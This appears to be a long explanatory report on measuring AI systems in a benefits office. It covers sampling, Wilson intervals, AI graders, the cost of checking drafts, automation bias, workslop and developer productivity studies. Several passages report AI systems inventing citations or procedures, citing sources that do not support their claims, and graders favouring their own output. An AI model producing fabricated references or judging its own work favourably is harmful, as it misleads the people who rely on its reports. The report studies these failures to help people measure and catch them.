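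The office will also want to test some letters that it deliberately collected or wrote, such as letters that mention violence or fall outside the scope. It should report those results separately, because the share of such letters in the test set doesn't reflect how often they arrive.

### Keeping some letters back

A team usually improves a system by trying different instructions and keeping whichever version scores best, but that score will be too high. Suppose the team tests 20 versions on the same 200 changes, and each version's true rate of finding changes is 90%. Luck typically moves a score by about 2 points in either direction. If the versions fail on different letters, the best of the 20 will probably score around 94%.

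To avoid this, the office can divide its test set into a development part and a final part before anyone sees a result. The team can study and reuse the development part as often as it likes. Someone who doesn't write the instructions keeps the final part and runs only the chosen version on it. If the team then reads the mistakes and edits the instructions to fix them, the office needs new letters for the next final test.

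The 400 letters used to test whether the clerks agreed belong in the development part, because they shaped the clerks' rules. All letters from one claimant should also go into the same part. People often repeat themselves when they write again, and the final test is too easy if it includes near copies of letters the team has already studied.

### How far off the figure could be

Suppose a random test set contains 20 changes and the system finds 18 of them. Its recall in the test is 90%, but another 20 changes might have given 80% or 100%. A *95% confidence interval* is a range of true rates that are compatible with the result, worked out by a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a simple share such as recall, a good method is the one Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

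(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of changes found, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 out of 20, this gives (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The formula most textbooks teach first, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 77% to 103%, even though the share found can't exceed 100%.

| Changes found | Recall in the test | 95% Wilson interval |
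|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

For recall, n is the number of changes in the test, not the number of letters. An office that tests 400 letters may have a large sample for counting false alarms but a tiny one for counting misses. Desai and colleagues found the same problem in leading social science journals. In one case, researchers had human labels for 50 of 68,000 posts. If a category covers 5% of posts, 50 posts will contain two or three examples.

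Verifying the office's criterion of 98% requires a large test set. A system that finds 196 of 200 changes scores exactly 98%, but the interval runs from 95% to 99%, so the system could be worse than the clerks, who find 96%. To raise the lower end of the interval to 98%, the system would have to find every change in a test set of at least 189. If its real recall is 99%, it will miss a few, and the office will need about 750 changes, more than the 500 that arrive in a month.

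The same caution applies when a sample contains no errors. Suppose experts read 300 random draft replies and find no serious errors. If 1% of all drafts contained one, the chance of drawing 300 clean drafts would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 1%, which would mean 100 serious errors among 10,000 replies a month. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the sample size. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the experts would have to read 3,000 drafts without finding a serious error.

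When the office compares two versions of the system, it should run both on the same letters and look at the ones where their results differ. Suppose version A finds 180 of 200 changes and version B finds 186. B found 10 changes that A missed, and A found 4 that B missed. The versions did equally well on each of the other 186 letters, so those letters don't help the office choose between them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, so B's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

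These calculations account only for chance differences in which cases the office drew. They assume that the reference answers are correct and that next month's letters will resemble this month's. The Wilson formula also assumes that the office drew cases at random, with each case equally likely to be chosen. A weighted sample like the one above, where one letter can stand for 20, usually needs a wider interval.

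### Running the same case more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same letter because it normally picks its words partly at random. A system that is right 90% of the time may therefore be wrong tomorrow about a letter it got right today. If the runs are independent, it will be right eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Real runs are rarely independent. A system might get the same 90% of letters right every time and the other 10% wrong, so that 90% would pass all eight runs. To find out where its system falls between 43% (the figure for independent runs) and 90%, the office has to run a sample of letters repeatedly. Letters that fail every time probably involve a misunderstood rule or missing information. Letters that fail only sometimes are easier to catch, because the office can run each letter three times and send it to a clerk if the answers differ.

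Running the same letters repeatedly doesn't make the sample bigger. If an office ran 100 letters eight times each and entered n = 800 in Wilson's formula, the resulting interval would be much too narrow.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best reached 92.4%. The gap was far wider for weaker models. Across all 18, the share of families a model solved at least once exceeded the share it solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

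For the best models, repetition alone would produce much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time will pass all four independent tries about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the prompts from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the percentages are not error rates for everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. An office whose system reads images of letters should therefore test it on real scans, including creased ones, rather than on clean typed text. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of the prompts, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the rest.

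How much consistency matters depends on the task. The system flags each letter once, so average recall determines how many changes it misses. But two people who report the same change in slightly different words should get the same treatment, and an office that checks only the average won't notice when they are treated differently. Consistency matters even more for an agent that has to complete eight steps on every letter, since one failed step can make the whole job fail.

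### Code, experts and AI graders

Somebody or something has to mark the outputs, and there are three main choices.

| Marking | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code check | Answers with one correct form, such as a date or a yes-or-no flag | Fails right answers in an unexpected form |
| Expert reviewer | Judgements of meaning, quality and harm | Slow, costly and often inconsistent |
| AI grader | Large numbers of free-text outputs | Makes errors of its own, often all in one direction |

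Code is the cheapest way to check outputs and gives the same result every time. The office can use it to compare flags with the clerks' labels and to check that every amount in a draft matches the claimant's record. But code can rarely check everything, even in a subject full of equations. *StringQFT* (2026), a textbook resource for theoretical physics, contains 1,073 questions. Software can check 499 of them, while 573 need a person to assess a written response.

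Experts mark outputs better when they have something to compare each one with. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI product with a paid professional's, and count a success only if the AI's is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The benefits office could similarly show its reviewers each of the system's replies beside an old one that a good clerk wrote to the same letter, without revealing which came from the system.

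Experts still disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of evidence on exam marking. In one study of programming courses, 28 graders who shared a rubric agreed almost no more than chance would predict, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a set of British medical exams, examiner strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. The paper concludes that both human and AI examiners need validating.

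### How good AI graders are

The office can test an AI grader on outputs that experts have already marked, without showing it their verdicts. The office should then calculate the share of right outputs that the grader passes and the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Overall agreement with the experts has the same weakness as accuracy, because if 78% of the outputs are right, a grader that passes everything will match the experts' verdicts 78% of the time.

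Some AI graders do about as well as people. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in household robots, an AI grader matched the majority verdict of three people on about 90% of sampled items, similar to the rate at which the people agreed with each other. The grader also marked 273 recorded episodes a second time and reached the same outcome on every one. This suggests that it is consistent but does not show that it is accurate, because it could have made the same mistakes both times.

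Agreement between people is a low bar on some tasks. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, any two of the four people gave an image exactly the same label only 58% of the time on average. The grader agreed with each person slightly more than the people agreed with one another, and it agreed even more with their majority label (kappa of 0.73). A fifth person would therefore not have made the measurement more reliable. But the people's labels were uncertain, and when markers differ this much, the rubric is the first thing to examine.

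Another grader, in *OCTAVE* (2026), was much too strict. Models in this benchmark build browser games, and the researchers compared the grader with people on 241 requirements. People passed 75.9% of them, while the grader passed 46.9%. The grader failed 81 requirements that people had passed and passed 11 that people had failed.

The errors were also uneven. In the benchmark's "public" group, people passed 85.4% of requirements and the grader passed 47.0%. In the "hidden" group, people passed 60.0% and the grader 46.7%. The grader's results would therefore suggest that models handle both groups about equally well, but people's pass rates differed by 25 points. *OCTAVE* had only one person look at each game, so some of the errors may be the reviewers' rather than the grader's. The comparison also leaves out 66 requirements on which people couldn't reach a verdict.

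Checking one AI grader with another takes no expert time, but the two may make the same mistakes. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese finance exams, had a second model re-mark 128 answers from each system. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.94, and no system's overall score moved by more than 1.7 points. This is good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the choice of grader, but weaker evidence that the marks were right. Desai and colleagues found a similar weakness in social science, where researchers sometimes checked AI labels against an older automatic tool. For six of the eight tasks with an off-the-shelf tool, nobody had checked the tool on that task either.

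A grader's instructions need as much care as the choice of model. Pita describes studies in which GPT-4 looked for appeals to authority in online comments. When researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each moral theme, the model found only about 15% of the appeals to authority that people had marked. When other researchers listed all the themes at once and asked which applied, it found far too many. GPT-4 is an old model, but an office that rewords its grader's instructions should still retest the grader against expert labels. Otherwise, scores may change even though the system being graded hasn't.

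AI graders may also favour AI work. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If the same model writes and marks the office's replies, it may pass a draft partly because it would have produced the same text. Using a different model as the grader is a sensible precaution, but the office still has to compare that model's marks with the experts'.

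Graders do worst when the quality they are judging is hard to write down. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton showed language models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had judged, and had the models choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

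With only 92 pairs, the Wilson interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, so even the best model may have been little better than guessing. A score somewhat below 50% could also be due to chance rather than a tendency to pick weak proposals. Still, the newer models showed no sign of improvement here, although they are stronger on most benchmarks. The benefits office has more reason to trust a grader to check whether a reply answers every question than to decide which of two replies shows better judgement.

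### Correcting a grader's score

If the office knows how often its grader is wrong in each direction, it can correct the score:

true rate = (reported rate − share of wrong outputs passed) / (share of right outputs passed − share of wrong outputs passed)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct drafts and 50% of incorrect ones, and passes 85% of drafts overall. The true share of correct drafts is (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 78%. If 778 of 1,000 drafts are correct, the grader passes about 739 of them and 111 of the 222 incorrect ones, for a total of 850.

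The same formula can raise a score. *OCTAVE*'s strict grader passed 102 of the 183 requirements that people had passed (56%) and 11 of the 58 that they had failed (19%). If it passed 40% of a new batch of requirements, the formula would give an estimated true rate of about 57%.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the two error rates used to calculate it. The rate for wrong outputs is usually the less certain of the two, because a decent system produces few wrong outputs to test the grader on. If the office based its 50% on 10 passes among 20 wrong drafts, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 30% to 70%. Even if the other two numbers were exact, the true share of good drafts could then be anywhere from 60% to 85%. The office can narrow this range by collecting more wrong drafts for the test.

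The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on new drafts as it did in the test. A better model may produce fewer but more convincing wrong drafts, and the grader may pass more than half of them. The grader's error rates can differ between types of output, as they did between the two groups of requirements in *OCTAVE*, so each type may need its own correction.

Prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, avoids applying old error rates to new work. The office has the AI grader mark every draft and has experts mark a random sample from the same batch. It then measures how far the grader's average is from the experts' on that sample, and shifts the grader's average for the whole batch by the same amount.

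Suppose the grader marks 10,000 drafts and passes 85% of them. Experts mark a random sample of 200 and pass 156 (78%), while the grader passed 170 of the same 200 (85%). The grader's pass rate on the sample was 7 points too high, so the office corrects the overall pass rate from 85% to 78%.

The office could have gotten the 78% from the experts' sample alone. The other 9,800 grades are meant to reduce the uncertainty, and how much they reduce it depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about individual drafts. Here they disagree on 30 of the 200, so the extra grades only reduce the uncertainty from 5.7 points in either direction to about 5.3, which is hardly worth the effort.

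If the grader and the experts disagreed on only 8 of the 200 drafts, with errors in both directions, the uncertainty would fall to about 3 points. Experts working alone would have to mark nearly 800 drafts to match that. This is consistent with Desai and colleagues, who write that the wider family of methods that use labelled data to correct a model's labels tends to bring small gains, and that nobody can guarantee an improvement in a particular case. An office with a poor grader will usually gain more from rewriting the grader's instructions, or from having experts mark another hundred drafts, than from using a more sophisticated formula.

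The sample that the experts review has to be random. If staff try to save time by reviewing only the drafts that the grader failed, they will correct its false alarms but never see the bad drafts that it passed.

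## What checking costs and which errors get through

Once the benefits office has measured how often its drafts are wrong, it has to decide how carefully clerks should read them before signing. Reading takes time, and some errors will get past any reader. The full time that an AI draft takes therefore has three parts:

full time per item = checking time + (share of items with a caught error × repair time) + (share of items with a missed error × later cost)

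Suppose the office starts with its simplest replies, such as those that confirm a payment date. The figures are again invented. A clerk writes one of these replies in 6 minutes, half the average for all replies. About 2% contain an error, which takes staff an hour to correct later. If the system writes the draft, a clerk checks it in 2 minutes, but 15% of the drafts are wrong. Clerks catch four in five of the wrong drafts and take 8 minutes to fix each one they catch.

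| Minutes per reply | Written by a clerk | AI draft, 80% of errors caught | AI draft, 50% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or checking | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairs before sending | 0 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Later cost of missed errors | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Full time | 7.2 | 4.76 | 7.1 |
| Replies sent with an error | 2% | 3% | 7.5% |

The saving is 34%, though a manager who compared only the 2 minutes with the 6 would report 67%. It falls to about 1% if clerks catch only half the errors, and if they catch fewer than about 49%, writing the replies by hand would be faster.

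Timing the clerks would hide this. Those who catch half the errors finish a reply in 2.6 minutes, while those who catch 80% take 2.96 minutes because they stop to fix more drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls such timing the "stopwatch view" of time saved, and contrasts it with a "ledger view" that also includes what errors cost afterwards.

Even the careful clerks send out more errors than before, 3% instead of 2%. Lijo suggests reporting the loss per error above which the drafts stop being worthwhile. The careful clerks save 3.04 minutes per reply before sending and let through one extra error per hundred replies, so the drafts are worthwhile as long as the loss per error is less than about 304 minutes. For clerks who catch half the errors, the limit is only 62 minutes. The office's figure of 60 minutes covers only staff time, so even slight harm to claimants would mean the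 drafts aren't worthwhile for these clerks.

Checking also limits how much time a perfect system could save. The professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval take an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output takes 109 minutes. Lijo calculates that with an expert reviewing every output, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake. The "roughly 100x faster" in OpenAI's announcement counts only the model's time. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but even a model that responded instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7.

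### How much checking pays

Lijo treats checking as a search in which each further minute finds the same share of the errors that remain. If 2 minutes of reading finds 80% of errors, another 2 minutes finds 80% of the rest. A clerk should stop when more reading would cost more than it saves. Under Lijo's assumptions, that happens when the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to

average time to find an error / (later cost − repair time)

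For the office, this is 1.24 / (60 − 8), or about 2.4%. (Finding 80% of errors in 2 minutes implies an average of 1.24 minutes to find one.) When 15% of drafts are wrong, reaching that point takes about 2.3 minutes, so the clerks' 2 minutes is close to the best choice.

By this formula, a better model would make the work faster but no more accurate, unless its error rate fell below 2.4%, at which point checking would no longer be worth the time. If the better model got only 5% of drafts wrong, a clerk who knew this would do best to check for less than a minute, and 2.4% of replies would still go out with an error. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If clerks using the original model could find errors twice as fast, the best checking time would fall to 1.6 minutes and the share of wrong replies to 1.2%.

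A clerk who trusts the system too much does worse than either. If the clerk believes 3% of drafts are wrong when 15% are, they would check each draft for about 17 seconds and send 12% of replies with an error. The measured time would be about half a minute per reply, including repairs. Counting the time later lost to the errors sent, the total would be 7.7 minutes, more than writing the reply by hand.

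Lijo tested this idea on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs against company filings. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it caught every error. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the remaining errors got through because it checked less. The experiment tested only one model, with the costs written into its instructions, and that model usually checked everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually as the formula recommends. We therefore can't infer from these results how long clerks would spend reading.

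### Cheap and costly checks

How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with. A programmer can run tests on code in seconds, and a clerk can check an extracted date against the scan beside it at a glance. Checking a statement about entitlement takes longer because the clerk has to find the rule, read the claimant's record and work out the answer, which is most of the work of writing the reply.

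Quick checks catch some kinds of error more often than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were on the same screen. In the office, showing a clerk the scan beside an extracted move-in date would help them notice a wrong digit, but not a date that the rules don't count.

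Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The remaining seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. People have similar trouble with AI-written clinical notes, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology in healthcare. It cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, but notes that few studies measure editing at all.

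Even code can take time to check when tests don't cover everything that matters. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research group METR, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. In 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

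Checking can take longer than producing the output and still be worthwhile. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used language models to settle a nearly 15-year-old open question about a machine-learning algorithm. They spent longer reviewing the argument than producing it with the models, mainly because the models left gaps and ambiguities, but this was still far less work than finding the proof from scratch would have been. There is much less time for checking when the task is a 6-minute reply.

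Doctors' replies to patients are probably the closest match to the office's letters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. AI drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included irrelevant details. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea, the AI draft suggested a change of diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. The researchers warn that editing such drafts may take longer than writing a reply, but they compared texts and have not yet timed the doctors.

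*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages.

Unused drafts also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response. If the office's clerks spent 20 seconds glancing at each draft and used one in five, that would take 100 seconds per draft used and almost double the checking time.

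### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Experts have it too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

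Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received sound advice.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If the office's clerks caught only 44% of errors, each reply would take almost 7.6 minutes in total, and the office would be better off without the system.

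Reviewers who can't do a task alone have little to check a model's output against, so they may accept wrong answers even when they are careful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The questions were hard, and even people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

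Reviewers have done better with material they know well. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the invented procedures, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This result is encouraging, but it is based on a single error.

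Errors were also common in most of these experiments, at 12 in 40 for the mammograms and four in seven for the emissions figures that Beck and colleagues scored. Errors are usually rarer in normal work, and people tend to miss a larger share of things that are rare, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls the *prevalence effect*. The office's clerks may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the system improves.

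People also adjust how much they check. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they checked less when they were rushed or thought the stakes were low. This can be sensible for an internal note, but the clerk who signs a benefits letter may not always recognize the stakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, but their answers can't show how many mistakes they found.

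The office can measure its catch rate by mixing faulty drafts into the clerks' ordinary work and making sure that none is sent out. The faults should resemble the system's real ones, including omissions. If the clerks catch 32 of 40 faulty drafts, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%. The saving in the example could be anywhere from 18% to 44% across that interval, even if every other figure were exact.

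### Making drafts easier to check

The office could tell its clerks to be more careful, but changing what they see is likely to help more. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. (The bonus was only 75 pence, for the top 10%.)

The system should link each claim to its source. For example, the clerk should see the relevant line of the record beside every amount in a draft. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers nearly 25% faster when the model highlighted the facts it had used. But links can create false confidence, because models sometimes cite sources that don't support what they write. Software can confirm that a quoted line is in the record, but the clerk still has to decide whether the line supports the claim.

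Links don't reveal omissions. To catch those, the system could list each question in the letter next to the sentence that answers it, so that an unanswered question has a blank beside it. The system may overlook a question when it makes the list, so the clerk should still read the letter first.

Clerks should first see the part of a draft most likely to contain errors, because a reader with 2 minutes will find more errors by starting there. In a benefits letter, that part is probably the statement about entitlement. The office can set the order using the errors it found in testing instead of relying on the model's confidence. This rule follows from treating checking as a search for errors, and an office that adopts it should test whether clerks start to ignore the rest of the draft.

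Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion can also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct in cases where the AI was unsure. Those who saw only the evidence the AI had gathered did better than unaided people when its verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Those who also saw the verdict tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. For borderline letters, the office could show clerks the sentence that might report a change and ask for their decision before revealing the flag.

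A short question can make reviewers less likely to over-rely on AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks with an AI-generated plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the five. Asking what the AI had assumed in its plan reduced overreliance without adding to mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question worked less well. An office that chose between such questions by staff preference could therefore pick the less effective one.

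Outputs should be short. Every extra sentence takes time to read and may contain an error, so a background paragraph that the claimant didn't ask for adds reading time even when it is correct. Tim Burdick, a physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, works with doctors who say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that doctors would have to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially.

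Correcting a draft should take as little effort as possible. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and those participants let more errors through. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But an office that loses 60 minutes to each missed error and only a few to each false alarm would lose time overall. A clerk who spots a problem but has no time to fix it should be able to pass the draft on with one click.

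### Workslop

When the person who produces a draft doesn't check it, the checking usually falls to whoever receives it. In September 2025, Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching and workplace software company, named the result *workslop*. They define it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

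BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month and that each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. It estimates the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, notes that the monthly figure is based on self-reported salaries as well as time spent.

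All of this relies on people's memory and opinion. Nobody examined the documents, and recipients may have blamed AI for poor work that a colleague wrote unaided. The survey didn't compare the time lost to workslop with the time lost to other bad work. The $9 million leaves out any time the senders saved, so it isn't a net loss. BetterUp's figure of 15.4% for workslop's share of all work received is hard to interpret. If 60% of people had received none, workslop would have to make up over a third of what the others received, so the percentage probably describes only the people who had encountered it.

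BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. Its summary ends by recommending its own platform, and its chief executive co-wrote the follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026). The figures may still be right, but they are better evidence that many workers recognise the problem than of what it costs.

Niederhoffer and colleagues report that 53% of respondents admitted sending coworkers AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. This may be the more persuasive figure, because people have little reason to invent such an admission. The report also found that 41% had leaders who encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and an aim that broad leaves nobody able to say what a good output is.

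Software developers describe the same shift of effort. In a survey for *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. One complained that colleagues produced text and code faster with AI, while others spent disproportionately longer correcting it. A team that measured only the time spent producing work would record a gain and miss the extra time spent on corrections.

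### The Deloitte report

The recipient may not catch the errors either. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed a computer system that helps the government penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. In October, the Associated Press reported that one was a book supposedly by a law professor at the same university, with a title well outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

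Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the new version that the team had used a language model. The company agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly attribute the errors to AI. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can search for a title in a minute or open a judgment and look for the quotation. But footnotes make a document look as if someone has already checked them. Rudge knew the professor's work well enough to be suspicious, but a reader who didn't would have had to look up every reference. The benefits office can have software confirm that every rule cited in a draft exists before the clerk opens it, so the clerk can spend the 2 minutes checking whether the rule applies to the claimant.

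## Telling whether AI has improved the work

People are often poor judges of how much time AI saves them, and using the tool doesn't necessarily correct their estimates. Asking the benefits office's clerks is the easiest way to find out whether AI has made them faster, but their answers could be wrong even though they would probably be honest.

### What people believe about their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a trial METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source software projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

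The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, even though they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

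The same gap appears in much simpler work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants. In one experiment, some people predicted how long it would take to do small tasks, such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you message. Others did the tasks, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
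|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. They may have overlooked the time it takes to write a request, which averaged 48.7 seconds, longer than they spent on the reply. AI saved an average of 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. All of that saving came from the harder tasks, because on the easiest ones, such as 27 + 56, people took 10 seconds longer with AI.

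Using AI made people's judgement worse. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had just worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this within a single session, so it may not hold for someone who has used a tool for months. The tasks all took less than five minutes, and GPT-4o is now an old model, although a better model wouldn't much reduce the time people spend typing.

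One possible explanation is that people mistake an easier task for a faster one. In the timed experiment, people who used AI rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who didn't. Some of METR's developers also said working with AI took less effort. An office may well want to make its clerks' work less tiring, but it should ask about effort separately and time the work directly.

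### Why the 2025 slowdown is out of date

METR's finding that developers took 19% longer with AI is based on the tools of early 2025 and may not hold for current ones. The estimate was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, which left AI less to contribute, and METR warned at the time against applying the figure to other settings.

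METR (2026) published a follow-up in February 2026. The study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new ones | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals include zero change. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up and that these figures understate the gain. More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on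 something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, though in the first trial they didn't know that it was slowing them down. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the assumption some support. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole follow-up, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks they held back were like these, the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

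The same problem may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also warns that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

So the slowdown has probably turned into a speedup, though nobody knows how large. In the first trial, what developers believed differed from what METR measured by almost 40 percentage points. That gap still matters because an organisation can have much better tools than those of early 2025 and still misjudge how much time they save.

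### Time saved and value added

Even a correct figure for time saved can exaggerate how much AI has improved the work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One asked how long people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

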